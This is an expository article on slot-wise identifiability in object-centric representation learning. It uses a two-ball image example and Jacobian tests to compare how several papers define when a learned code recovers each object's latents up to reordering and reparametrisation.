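# Disentangled Representations as Slot-Wise Identification: When a Model Recovers the Hidden Parts of a Scene up to Order and Reparametrisation

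## What are the scene, the generator and the learned code?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts an observation such as a photograph. It is called disentangled when each of its parts captures one hidden part of the data, such as a single object in the photograph, and nothing about the others. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe the term as "vague and not very well-defined", but it has a precise definition for scenes that contain several objects. Under that definition, a representation is disentangled when the model undoes the process that made the data, except that it may list the objects in a different order and encode each one differently.

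### Two balls in a picture

A simple example is a picture of a red ball and a blue ball on a plain background. The red ball moves only within the left half, the blue ball only within the right half, and nothing else changes. Four numbers therefore determine the whole picture. The red ball's horizontal and vertical positions within its half are x1 and y1, and the blue ball's are x2 and y2. Each coordinate runs from -1 to 1, where 0 is the middle of the half and the extremes are the furthest the ball can go while staying entirely inside it. In each new picture, the four coordinates are drawn independently and uniformly from [-1, 1]. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) train models on 64 by 64 pixel images of a similar scene in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*.

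The four coordinates are the latent variables of the scene: hidden quantities that determine an observation but do not appear in the data. The observation is the image itself, which at that size is a list of 12,288 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A slot is a group of latent variables that belong together, usually because they describe one object. Slot 1 is z_1 = (x1, y1), slot 2 is z_2 = (x2, y2), and z = (z_1, z_2) stands for all four numbers. (The letter x without a number always means the whole image.)

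The generator f is the function that turns latents into an observation, x = f(z). In the two-ball example, f is the program that takes four coordinates and draws the picture. Researchers who study real photographs have no access to f and must make assumptions about it.

The support is the set of latent values that can occur in the data, written Z_supp for the training data. Here it is the full four-dimensional cube, since every position of the red ball can occur with every position of the blue one. In one experiment, Lachapelle and colleagues let the balls move only up and down, and left out every picture with both balls in the upper half. The support of the two heights is then an L shape, a square with one quarter missing. The heights also stop being independent, because a high red ball now implies a low blue one. Real scenes have many such dependencies (a cup is more likely where there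 is a table), and *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) allows arbitrary ones between objects. The example here uses a uniform cube to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Why the picture determines the positions

The two-ball generator is invertible, meaning that different coordinates always give different pictures, so one can recover the coordinates from the picture. The centre of the red pixels gives x1 and y1, and the centre of the blue pixels gives x2 and y2.

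This depends on how the scene is set up. If both balls were red and could move over the whole picture, swapping their positions would change z but not the image, so no procedure could recover z from the image. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*. They trained an existing method on pictures of several balls and measured how well the learned variables correlated with the true ones. The correlation score was close to its maximum of 1 when the balls could be told apart by colour, but at most 1/k for k balls when the colours were random. In the running scene, either the colours or the separate halves would be enough to tell the balls apart. The halves also stop one ball from passing in front of the other, which matters because the position of a completely covered ball can't be recovered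 from the image.

The theory usually assumes that the generator f is a diffeomorphism, which is slightly stronger than assuming it is invertible. A diffeomorphism is a differentiable one-to-one map whose inverse is also differentiable. On the number line, u → 2u + 1 is a diffeomorphism. The map u → u³ is differentiable and one-to-one but is not a diffeomorphism, because its inverse is infinitely steep at zero. In the two-ball example, the balls need soft edges, because with hard edges a pixel would jump from background to red when the ball reached it, and f would not be differentiable. Given soft edges, f is a diffeomorphism from the cube of coordinates onto the set of pictures it can produce.

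Derivatives also show which parts of the picture respond to which ball. The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its first derivatives, with one row for each number in the image and one column for each latent variable. For the two balls it has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and each entry is the rate at which one pixel value changes with one coordinate. The columns for x1 and y1 are zero in every row for the right half of the picture, because moving the red ball doesn't affect those pixels. The columns for x2 and y2 are zero in the rows for the left half. Within each ball's own half, most entries are also zero. The nonzero ones are for pixels near the ball, so the pattern changes from one picture to the next. Much of the later theory consists of assumptions about this pattern.

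### The learned code

A model that learns from pictures alone usually has two parts: an encoder ĝ, which takes an image x and returns a code ẑ = ĝ(x), and a decoder f̂, which takes a code and returns an image. For the two balls, suppose that the code has four numbers, as many as there are true latents, and that the first two form the learned slot ẑ_1 and the last two form ẑ_2. Lachapelle and colleagues make the same assumption about the size of the code.

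Training adjusts the encoder ĝ and the decoder f̂ to reduce the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image x and its reconstruction f̂(ĝ(x)). If the decoder draws the red ball one pixel too far to the left, the error is small but positive. If the error is zero and all the functions are continuous, the model reconstructs every image in the training support exactly. The error compares only pixels and has no term for balls, coordinates, or which number goes in which slot.

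### Must two good models agree?

Suppose two groups train separate models on the same two-ball pictures, and both reach zero reconstruction error. Must their codes agree exactly, and if not, how much can they differ? Statisticians call this the question of identifiability. In the strict sense of Hyvärinen and colleagues, a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Identifiability is a property of the model, so a better estimation method or a larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

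A coin toss illustrates identifiability. Let θ be the probability of heads. Enough tosses determine θ, so this model is identifiable. If a computer instead draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. That probability is about 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases. The tosses do determine the ratio, so μ and σ are identifiable up to a common scale factor. The phrase "up to" introduces the changes that the data cannot detect.

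Codes for images raise the same difficulty. Lachapelle and colleagues explain it by taking the true generator f and any invertible map v from latent values to latent values, then defining a second model whose latents are ẑ = v⁻¹(z) and whose decoder applies v and then f. This model outputs f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z), the same picture. If v halves every number, the second model stores positions on a doubled scale, and if v exchanges the two slots, it lists the blue ball first. Few people would call either a failure. But v may also blend the two balls' coordinates, and perfect reconstruction alone does not rule this out.

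Exact agreement is therefore too much to expect. It is more useful to ask which maps v remain possible under added assumptions about the generator or the distribution of the latents. For slots, the aim is to leave only maps that reorder the slots and re-encode each one separately.

### From mixed voices to objects

The question is much older than neural networks that process images. Its best-known form is the cocktail party problem, in which several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. Blind source separation is the task of recovering the voices from the recordings with little or no knowledge of how the voices mixed.

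Independent component analysis, the standard approach since the 1980s and 1990s, treats each recording as a weighted sum of statistically independent sources. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes the ambiguities that cannot be avoided. A loud voice with a small weight gives the same recording as a quiet voice with a large one, the numbering of the speakers is arbitrary, and a constant can move from a source into the background level. Under suitable assumptions these are the only ambiguities, unless two or more sources follow a bell curve. If s1 and s2 are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, the same is true of (s1 + s2)/√2 and (s1 - s2)/√2, and the recordings cannot be used to tell which pair is real. Factor analysis, an older statistical method built on bell-curve factors, has the same problem. Forré traces the mathematics of this exception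 to theorems about the bell curve from the 1930s to the 1950s, which signal-processing researchers rediscovered and popularised in the 1990s.

The uniform coordinates of the two balls fall outside the exception, but the linear theory still does not apply to them, because a picture of a ball is not a weighted sum of the ball's coordinates. Moving the ball twice as far does not change the same pixels by twice as much. For general nonlinear mixtures, independence of the sources is not enough to recover them, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review remedies that use extra information, such as the order of observations in time.

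Independent subspace analysis treats a group of signals as one source. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a party where separate groups of people discuss separate topics, so voices within a group depend on one another while the groups are independent. The method tries to recover the groups but not the individual signals within them. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* states that in the linear case, once the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, one can determine the groups up to their order and a rotation or reflection within each. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) contains a nonlinear counterpart, in which any invertible map within a group replaces the rotation or reflection. Such a group is very close to a slot. For example, the position of the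 red ball is a two-number source, and a method may recover it without recovering x1 and y1 individually.

Research on objects in neural networks also led to identifiability results. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a network with one unit for each colour and one for each kind of fruit. A red apple and a green pear activate the units for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear would activate the same four, so the code doesn't record which colour goes with which fruit. Representing each object separately avoids this. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) introduced a network module that finds objects without labels by sorting an image's features into interchangeable slots, any of which can hold any object. Such methods worked on simple scenes well before anyone could explain why. Brady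 and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first identifiability result for object-centric representations, a proof that under stated conditions each learned slot must match one true object. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to objects that affect each other's appearance, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder.

### Why anyone wants separate slots

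One motive is interpretation. If one slot holds only the red ball, a person can see what the model has encoded about that ball by looking at two numbers. Another motive is editing. The thesis *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) presents a system that removes an object from a photograph by switching off its slot, or places it in a different photograph by moving its slot there. The most ambitious motive is reuse. Greff and colleagues argue that people understand unfamiliar situations by recombining familiar building blocks, and that neural networks would generalise better if they could do the same.

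It is still unclear how far slots deliver these benefits in practice. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, complained of a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples or help to find causal mechanisms. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, then ran a controlled test. They rendered scenes from three synthetic worlds, held back a fifth of the possible combinations of object properties, and trained networks to answer questions about the images from either slots or the ungrouped image features used to make the slots. On held-back combinations in one world, at medium difficulty and with a small question-answering network, slots reached 71.1% accuracy and the ungrouped features 58.8%. With easier training data and a larger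 network, the ungrouped features scored higher, at 85.4% against 82.5%. Slots also needed fewer images, which partly answers the complaint about evidence.

Slots do less well on photographs. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compared several slot models with ungrouped features on captioning and question answering. The ungrouped features beat the best slot model on both tasks, scoring 49.3% to its 48.6% on question answering. These comparisons measure how useful the slots of current networks are to a second network, not whether each slot holds the latents of exactly one object, so a poor score may come from slots that failed to separate the objects.

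## What exactly does the definition require?

Several papers formally define the idea of separate slots. The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues gives a convenient version for scenes with any number K of slots.

Let f be the true generator, a diffeomorphism, and let Z̄ be a set of latent values. A decoder f̂ disentangles the latents on Z̄ if there are a permutation π of the slot numbers 1, …, K and diffeomorphisms h_1, …, h_K such that, for every z in Z̄,

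f̂(h_1(z_π(1)), …, h_K(z_π(K))) = f(z).

The left-hand side puts the true slots in the order π, applies a separate map h_k to each, and passes the results through the learned decoder to produce a picture. The right-hand side is the picture that the true generator produces from z. The two pictures must be identical.

A first code for the two balls, Code A, meets this condition:

- ẑ_1 = (x2 + y2, x2 − y2)
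- ẑ_2 = (2x1, y1³ + y1)

Learned slot 1 stores the sum and difference of the blue ball's coordinates. Learned slot 2 stores the red ball's coordinates, with the horizontal position doubled and the vertical position passed through a cubic. So π(1) = 2 and π(2) = 1, and the two maps are h_1(u, w) = (u + w, u − w) and h_2(u, w) = (2u, w³ + w). For the scene z = (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6), the code is ẑ_1 = (0.8, −0.4) and ẑ_2 = (1, −0.625). The matching decoder inverts both maps to recover the original coordinates, then draws the balls in the right places. From slot 1, it recovers x2 = 0.2 as half the sum of 0.8 and −0.4, and y2 = 0.6 as half their difference. From slot 2, it recovers x1 = 0.5 as half of 1, and y1 = −0.5 as the only real solution of w³ + w = −0.625.

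### Clause by clause

The permutation π matches the learned slots one-to-one with the true slots. This rules out a code that stores the red ball twice and drops the blue one, and a code that packs both balls into one slot. The same π and the same set of maps must work for every z in Z̄, so no valid π exists for a model that puts the red ball in slot 1 for some scenes and in slot 2 for others.

Each h_k takes a single true slot as its input. Suppose a model stores the blue ball's position unchanged, ẑ_2 = (x2, y2), but rotates the red ball's position (x1, y1) about the centre of its half by x2 radians and stores the result as ẑ_1. Anyone with both slots can undo the rotation, so no information is lost. But ẑ_1 alone gives only the red ball's distance from the centre, not its direction. ẑ_1 can change when only the blue ball moves, so no function of (x1, y1) can produce it and the code fails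 the definition.

The maps h_k must also be diffeomorphisms. They must be one-to-one so that no information is lost. The map (u, w) → (u², w), for example, would give the same code to a ball on the left and a ball equally far to the right. They must also have a differentiable inverse, which is a stricter requirement. A slot holding (2x1, y1³) determines the red ball's position completely, but it fails because the inverse of the cube is not differentiable at zero. The extra y1 in Code A avoids this problem. Few people would say that (2x1, y1³) separates the balls any less well, so this requirement is a mathematical convenience that makes it possible to use derivatives as a test.

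Together, the last two clauses require each learned slot to contain all the information about one true slot and no other information. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) explains its version of the condition in the same terms. The learned slot contains no other information because h_k takes a single true slot as its input, and it contains all the information about that slot because h_k has an inverse.

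Matched slots must also have the same size, because h_k is invertible. If a true slot has m numbers and its learned slot has n, the derivative of h_k is an n × m matrix. The derivative of the inverse map must be that matrix's inverse, and only a square matrix has a two-sided inverse, so m = n. If the red ball also varied in brightness, it would have three latents, and no learned slot of two numbers could match it. In the 2024 version, the learned code has the same list of slot sizes as the true latents, so π can exchange only slots of equal size.

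Trained networks seldom meet this size condition because nobody knows the true number of latents. Brady and colleagues add that larger codes make models easier to scale up. They use a training penalty that pushes surplus dimensions to carry no information. With surplus dimensions, a slot can meet the "all" requirement without meeting the "only" requirement, or the reverse. A three-number slot (x1, y1, x2) holds all of the red ball's information but also includes x2, while a slot with just x1 holds only information about the red ball but is missing y1.

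The definition is relative to a set Z̄, usually the training support Z_supp, and a model may satisfy it there but not on a larger set. The condition must hold for every z in Z̄, not just on average, so one exceptional scene is enough for a model to fail. The equality also requires perfect reconstruction, so a model with cleanly separated slots but a slightly blurred decoder does not qualify. Measuring how far a real network falls short of this ideal takes a separate score.

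### The condition on the encoder

The definition constrains the decoder, but people usually look at the code, which comes from the encoder. If ĝ inverts f̂ on the pictures in question, applying ĝ to both sides of the equation gives

ĝ(f(z)) = (h_1(z_π(1)), …, h_K(z_π(K))).

The left-hand side is the learned code ẑ. Slot by slot, the condition becomes

ẑ_k = h_k(z_π(k)) for every k and every z in Z̄.

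The entanglement map h = ĝ∘f sends true latents to learned ones. A code is disentangled when h only reorders the slots and applies a diffeomorphism within each. Deriving the encoder equation from the decoder equation requires the encoder ĝ to invert the decoder f̂. On images where it doesn't, the decoder equation can hold while the encoder equation fails.

### The Jacobian test

The encoder form leads to a test on derivatives. The Jacobian Dh contains the rate at which each learned number changes with each true one. Grouping its rows by learned slot and its columns by true slot divides it into K × K blocks, where block (k, j) describes how ẑ_k responds to z_j. If ẑ_k = h_k(z_π(k)), then block row k has the derivative of h_k in column π(k) and zeros elsewhere. So at every z in the set, each block row and each block column must contain exactly one non-zero block, and that block must be invertible.

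For Code A the Jacobian is:

| Learned slot | Learned number | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ_1 | x2 + y2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ẑ_1 | x2 − y2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ẑ_2 | 2x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ẑ_2 | y1³ + y1 | 0 | 3y1² + 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns x1 and y1 belong to the red ball, and x2 and y2 to the blue one. The top-left and bottom-right blocks are zero. The top-right block has determinant −2, and the bottom-left block has determinant 2(3y1² + 1), which is at least 2. Both of these blocks are therefore invertible in every scene, so Code A passes.

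Code B keeps the true coordinates unchanged but regroups them, with ẑ_1 = (x1, x2) and ẑ_2 = (y1, y2). The first slot holds the two horizontal positions and the second the two vertical ones:

| Learned slot | Learned number | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ_1 | x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ẑ_1 | x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ẑ_2 | y1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ẑ_2 | y2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four blocks are non-zero, but none is invertible, because each has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Code B therefore fails, even though every learned number equals one true coordinate. Sliding the red ball sideways changes slot 1 and raising it changes slot 2, so neither slot alone gives its position. Code B's failure depends on grouping the numbers by ball, which is the relevant grouping for objects. If each of the four numbers counted as its own slot, Code B would pass and Code A would fail, because x2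 + y2 mixes two coordinates.

Code C stores sums and differences across the balls, with ẑ_1 = (x1 + x2, y1 + y2) and ẑ_2 = (x1 − x2, y1 − y2):

| Learned slot | Learned number | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ_1 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ẑ_1 | y1 + y2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ẑ_2 | x1 − x2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ẑ_2 | y1 − y2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Here every block is invertible (three are the identity matrix and the fourth is its negative), but each row and column contains two invertible blocks. Slot 1 and the blue ball's position together determine the red ball's position. Slot 1 alone does not, because its value stays the same when the balls exchange coordinates.

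All three Jacobians are invertible as whole matrices, with determinants −4(3y1² + 1), −1 and 4. Each code keeps all the information about the scene and has a decoder that reconstructs every picture, so only the arrangement of the blocks distinguishes the three.

When Dh as a whole is invertible, it is enough to check that each block row has at most one non-zero block. An invertible matrix has no zero rows, so each block row has exactly one. It has no zero columns either, so the K non-zero blocks occupy K different block columns. Its rows are also linearly independent, so no non-zero block has more rows than columns. Since Dh has equal numbers of rows and columns in total, every non-zero block is square and therefore invertible. This means that when the learned code has no surplus dimensions, a slot that responds to only one ball registers every small movement of that ball.

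Checking a single scene is not enough. In the code that rotates the red ball's position by the angle x2, the unwanted block contains the derivative of the rotated position with respect to x2, which is zero only when x1 = y1 = 0. The code therefore passes the test when the red ball is exactly in the middle of its half of the picture, and fails otherwise.

Showing that the test implies the definition also takes an argument, because derivatives describe only small changes. The argument is short for the cube of two-ball scenes. Suppose the non-zero blocks are in the same places throughout the cube, and take two scenes that agree in slot π(k). The straight line between them stays inside the cube, and z_π(k) is constant along it. The derivatives of ẑ_k with respect to the other slots are zero, so ẑ_k is the same at both ends and is therefore a function of z_π(k) alone. Brady and colleagues prove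 this for less regular supports, under conditions on their shape, by using a curved path instead of the line.

### Why the relation works in both directions

The definition compares a learned code with the true latents, but the same comparison works between any two codes. Two codes are equivalent if one comes from the other by reordering the slots and applying a diffeomorphism inside each. This is an equivalence relation because it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

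Any code is equivalent to itself, since π and every h_k can be the identity. The relation is also symmetric. If ẑ_k = h_k(z_π(k)), then z_π(k) = h_k⁻¹(ẑ_k), and the inverse of a diffeomorphism is a diffeomorphism, so each true slot is a re-encoding of one learned slot. Inverting the map replaces each non-zero Jacobian block (k, j) with its inverse in position (j, k). For Code A, the block with diagonal entries 2 and 3y1² + 1 is replaced by one with diagonal entries 1/2 and 1/(3y1² + 1).

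The last check is composition. Suppose a second code z̃ satisfies z̃_k = q_k(ẑ_ρ(k)) for a permutation ρ and diffeomorphisms q_k. Substituting the first relation gives

z̃_k = q_k(h_ρ(k)(z_π(ρ(k)))),

which is again a diffeomorphism applied to one true slot. Applying Code A to its own output is an example. The two exchanges of slots cancel, and the result is

- slot 1: (2x1 + y1³ + y1, 2x1 − y1³ − y1)
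- slot 2: (2x2 + 2y2, (x2 − y2)³ + x2 − y2)

The formulas are messier, but slot 1 contains only the red ball and slot 2 only the blue one. Composing codes that fail, however, can produce one that passes. Applying Code B twice restores the true coordinates, and applying Code C twice doubles them.

So any two models that satisfy the definition for the same scenes are equivalent to each other as well as to the truth. If two trained models are not equivalent, at least one of them has failed, and we can tell this without access to the true latents. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two equivalent models can both be wrong. For example, a model with Code B is equivalent to one that lists the slots of Code B in the opposite order, but neither satisfies the definition.

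### Other wordings of the definition

Four other papers word the condition differently. Brady and colleagues (2023) called it slot identifiability, and Wiedemer and colleagues adapted that wording to restricted training data. Lachapelle and colleagues define 𝓑-disentanglement, where 𝓑 is the partition of the latents into slots. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) has the most general wording, which defines disentanglement through decomposable maps.

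| Paper | Part of the model it constrains | Direction of the map | Where it must hold | Slot sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues, 2023 | encoder | true to learned | whole latent space | all equal |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | encoder and decoder | true to learned | a subset in which each slot takes all its values | all equal |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | decoder | learned to true | training support | may differ |
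| Brady and colleagues, 2024 | decoder | true to learned | any stated set | may differ |
| Matthes and colleagues | decoder | true to learned | all latent configurations | may differ |

On the cube of two-ball scenes, Code A satisfies all five wordings, and Codes B and C satisfy none of them. The direction of the map makes no difference on this cube because the relation is symmetric. The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues uses both directions, one to explain its main theorem and the other in its proofs.

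The 2023 wording requires that for each true slot k there be a unique learned slot j and a diffeomorphism h_k with ẑ_j = h_k(z_k) for all z. It does not include a permutation, but one follows because the paper allows every combination of slot values. If two true slots shared one learned slot, h_1(z_1) would equal h_2(z_2) for every pair of values. Changing z_1 while holding z_2 fixed would then leave h_1(z_1) unchanged, so h_1 would be constant and therefore not a diffeomorphism.

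Wiedemer and colleagues include the permutation explicitly and require the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error on the training data. The training data must include every value of each slot but need not include every combination. The L-shaped support meets this requirement because each ball reaches every height, even though the balls are never both in the upper half. When the data contain all combinations, the condition reduces to the 2023 one.

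On a restricted set, however, "only" may be a very weak requirement, because the definition can separate two objects only to the extent that they vary separately. Suppose the blue ball always has the same coordinates within its half as the red ball has in its own. A learned slot holding the averages ((x1 + x2)/2, (y1 + y2)/2) then equals (x1, y1) in every scene that occurs, so it counts as a pure copy of the red ball. On the full cube, the same slot would be a mixture of the two balls' coordinates.

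Lachapelle and colleagues start from permutations of individual coordinates rather than of slots. A permutation respects the partition if it sends all of a slot's coordinates to a single slot, in any order. For two slots of two coordinates each, 8 of the 24 permutations do so. Code B applies one of the other 16, since it swaps y1 and x2 and so splits both balls. Lachapelle and colleagues' definition requires each true slot to depend on only one learned slot, and the map between the two codes to be a diffeomorphism as a whole. It does not separately require each slot's own map to be a diffeomorphism, but they prove that it is under further assumptions, including that the support is connected.

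Matthes and colleagues relax the condition in two ways. They allow fewer learned slots than objects, with each object still assigned to exactly one slot. They would call three balls in two slots, with one slot holding two of the balls, partially disentangled. They also drop the assumption that the generator is invertible. In the report's notation, their condition is f = f̂∘h, where each learned slot in h depends only on the objects assigned to it. This condition still makes sense when a scene contains two identical red balls, which can exchange places without changing the picture. If h gives two scenes the same code, f̂ produces the same picture for both, so h can discard only differences that the picture does not show.

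Because their maps need not be invertible slot by slot, the relation is not always symmetric. Suppose that only the heights vary, and that the training data contain only scenes with both balls near the bottom (heights between −1 and −0.5) or both near the top (between 0.5 and 1). Let slot 1 hold the red ball's height above the bottom of its band, and let slot 2 hold the blue ball's height unchanged. Each learned slot depends on one ball, and the two together determine the picture, so the code meets their definition. But slot 1 alone does not determine whether the red ball is near the bottom or the top, so the red ball's true height depends on both learned slots. The 2024 definition by Brady and colleagues rejects this code because the map for slot 1 is not one-to-one. Matthes and colleagues prove that for invertible generators their relation is symmetric if, whenever one slot is held fixed,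 the possible values of the others form a single connected piece. This condition fails here because, with slot 1 fixed, the blue ball's height can lie in either of two separate bands.

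## What does the definition leave free, and how does it compare with other definitions?

The definition lets a model reorder the slots and re-code each one with any diffeomorphism. Both freedoms are unavoidable because two models that differ only in these ways produce the same pictures, so no number of pictures can distinguish them.

### Why pictures cannot fix the order or the coordinates

Take any encoder ĝ and decoder f̂ for the two-ball pictures. Choose a permutation σ of the slots and a diffeomorphism q_k for each slot, and build a second encoder whose slots are

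z̃_k = q_k(ẑ_σ(k)).

The second decoder undoes the re-coding and the reordering and then applies f̂. The changes cancel, as they do for the arbitrary invertible map v in the 2023 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues. The two models therefore give the same reconstruction of every image, including images that neither was trained on.

Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the decoder, which rules out any second model that breaks the restriction. An arbitrary map can produce such a model, but a slot-wise map leaves the usual restrictions intact. If one pixel changes at rates a and b as the two numbers in a learned slot change, then its rates for that slot in the second model are the row (a, b) multiplied by the inverse of the Jacobian of q_k. Multiplying by an invertible matrix keeps a zero row zero and a non-zero row non-zero, so each pixel still responds to the same slot, even if that slot has a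 new number.

For example, suppose a pixel on the edge of the blue ball changes at rates 3 and 1 with x2 and y2. Code A stores x2 + y2 and x2 − y2, and the pixel changes at rates 2 and 1 with these. A pixel in the left half of the picture has rates 0 and 0 under both codes. If a decoder adds up one image per slot, re-coding a slot changes the formula for its image but not the image itself, so the sum stays the same. An assumption about which slot affects which pixel, or about whether the slots' images add, therefore holds for both models or for neither.

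A researcher might instead require the two numbers in a slot to be independent and uniform on [-1, 1], as the true coordinates are. This excludes a code that doubles every number, but it does not determine the coordinates. For example, a code could rotate the red ball's position about the centre of its half, by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero as the distance from the centre grows to 1. Each thin ring of positions turns as a whole, so areas do not change and the two numbers remain independent and uniform. But a ball that moves in a straight line can trace a curve in the code.

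### What the freedoms cost, and how to recover it

Code A has no label showing that slot 2 holds the red ball, but this is easy to find out by changing the numbers in slot 2, running the decoder, and seeing which ball moves. One check is enough because the definition requires the same matching between slots and balls in all scenes.

Units, origin and distances are harder to recover. In slot 2 of Code A, raising the red ball by 0.1 changes the stored height by 0.101 if the ball starts in the middle of its half, but by 0.371 if it ends at the very top. Numbers in different slots are not comparable either. Code A stores the blue ball's height through a sum and a difference and the red ball's through a cubic, so you can't tell which ball is higher by comparing the raw numbers.

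The definition also lets a slot mix the attributes of a single object. If the red ball varied in brightness b as well as position, a slot holding (x1 + b, x1 − b, y1) would still qualify, even though its first two numbers each combine position with brightness. Lachapelle and colleagues note that recovering blocks in this way is weaker than the usual aim of nonlinear independent component analysis, which is to recover each variable individually.

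Re-coding each slot separately still preserves several properties. Two scenes give the same value in a slot exactly when that slot's ball is in the same place in both. If a ball moves without jumps, its slot value also changes without jumps. The re-coding also preserves the mutual information between slots, which measures how much one ball's position reveals about the other's.

Recovering what the definition leaves free takes extra information. If the re-coding of a two-number slot is known to be affine (an invertible matrix plus a constant shift), it has six unknowns, and three pictures determine it if their ball positions are known and do not lie on one line. If the re-coding can be any diffeomorphism, a finite set of labelled pictures fixes the code only at the labelled positions, and a person has to rely on smoothness to estimate it in between.

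Separating the attributes within a slot requires an assumption about the numbers in the slot. In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) assume that each slot is a sum of contributions from attributes such as colour and shape, plus a constant and some noise. They also assume that each attribute's values form bell curves around a fixed list of concepts, such as red, green and blue. Given further conditions, and taking the slots as fixed, they prove that the data determine the attribute codes up to order and a shift. One condition is that the number of concepts in one attribute can't equal the product of the numbers in two others, presumably because an attribute with six concepts could otherwise be mistaken for a combination of two colours and three shapes. The result also depends on the slots already being in suitable coordinates, because an arbitrary re-coding of a slot would destroy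 the sum.

### Stricter and looser standards

The slot-wise standard is one of several in use. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) state the general form of these standards in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, a study of the scores researchers give to learned codes. An encoder identifies the latents up to a class of maps if the entanglement map h, which sends true latents to learned ones, belongs to that class. A smaller class makes a stricter standard. The table lists six standards, roughly from strict to loose, and shows whether each of the three codes meets them.

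| Standard | What h may do | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a non-zero constant | fails | passes | fails |
| Coordinate-wise re-coding | reorder the coordinates and apply an invertible function to each | fails | passes | fails |
| Slot-wise re-coding | reorder the slots and apply a diffeomorphism inside each | passes | fails | fails |
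| Partial disentanglement or better | any diffeomorphism for which some true coordinate does not depend on some learned one | passes | passes | passes |
| Affine | apply any invertible matrix and add a constant | fails | passes | passes |
| Invertible | any diffeomorphism | passes | passes | passes |

Code B passes the two strictest standards but fails the slot-wise one, so passing a stricter standard does not guarantee passing a looser one. The coordinate-wise standard permits any reordering of the four coordinates, including one that splits each ball's coordinates between slots. If the reordering must keep each ball's coordinates together, every coordinate-wise map is a slot-wise map. The coordinate-wise and slot-wise standards are the same when each slot holds a single number.

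The affine standard doesn't fit into a single order either, since it excludes Code A because of the cubic and admits Code C. It is useful in practice because a linear formula can read every true latent off the code. In Code C, for instance, x1 is half the sum of the first and third numbers. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) does not count a code as disentangled just because it meets the affine standard, since the matrix may still mix the variables, as it does in Code C.

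Partial disentanglement comes from Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. They draw a graph with an arrow from a learned coordinate to a true one whenever the true one depends on the learned one. A code is completely disentangled if the graph is a one-to-one matching, and partially disentangled if the graph is neither a matching nor complete. Code C is partially disentangled by this definition, because its horizontal numbers determine only the horizontal positions and its vertical numbers only the vertical ones, so 8 of the 16 possible arrows are missing. However, neither ball has its own slot. *Mechanistic Independence*, by Matthes and colleagues, instead uses "partial disentanglement" for a code that puts several whole objects into one slot.

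Unlike the slot-wise relation, this one depends on the direction of the map. Suppose there are three latents, and each learned number is one latent plus half the next, wrapping around from the third to the first. Each learned number depends on only two latents, but each latent depends on all three learned numbers. So the graph from learned numbers to true latents is complete, and the code is not even partially disentangled.

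The last row of the table shows what we can identify from the data without further assumptions. For sequences of images, the 2026 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues shows that two models give the same distribution of observations exactly when a diffeomorphism maps the latents and dynamics of one to those of the other.

### One protected block: content and style

The slot-wise standard generalises an earlier one in which only a single block of latents matters. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) analysed a common way of training on unlabelled images, which is to distort each image at random, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train an encoder to give the two versions similar codes. An encoder that gave every image the same code would do this perfectly but be useless, so training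 also needs a safeguard, such as pushing apart the codes of different images.

Their model divides the latents into content, which the distortion never changes, and style, which it may change. The two may depend on each other, and content may influence style. The content is block-identified if the learned content code is an invertible function of the true content, so that it holds all the information about content and none about style. The definition places this same condition on each h_k. No permutation is needed, because content is by definition the block that stays the same across the two versions, and the style need not be recovered. Brady and colleagues (2023) describe slot identifiability as an extension of this idea to several blocks.

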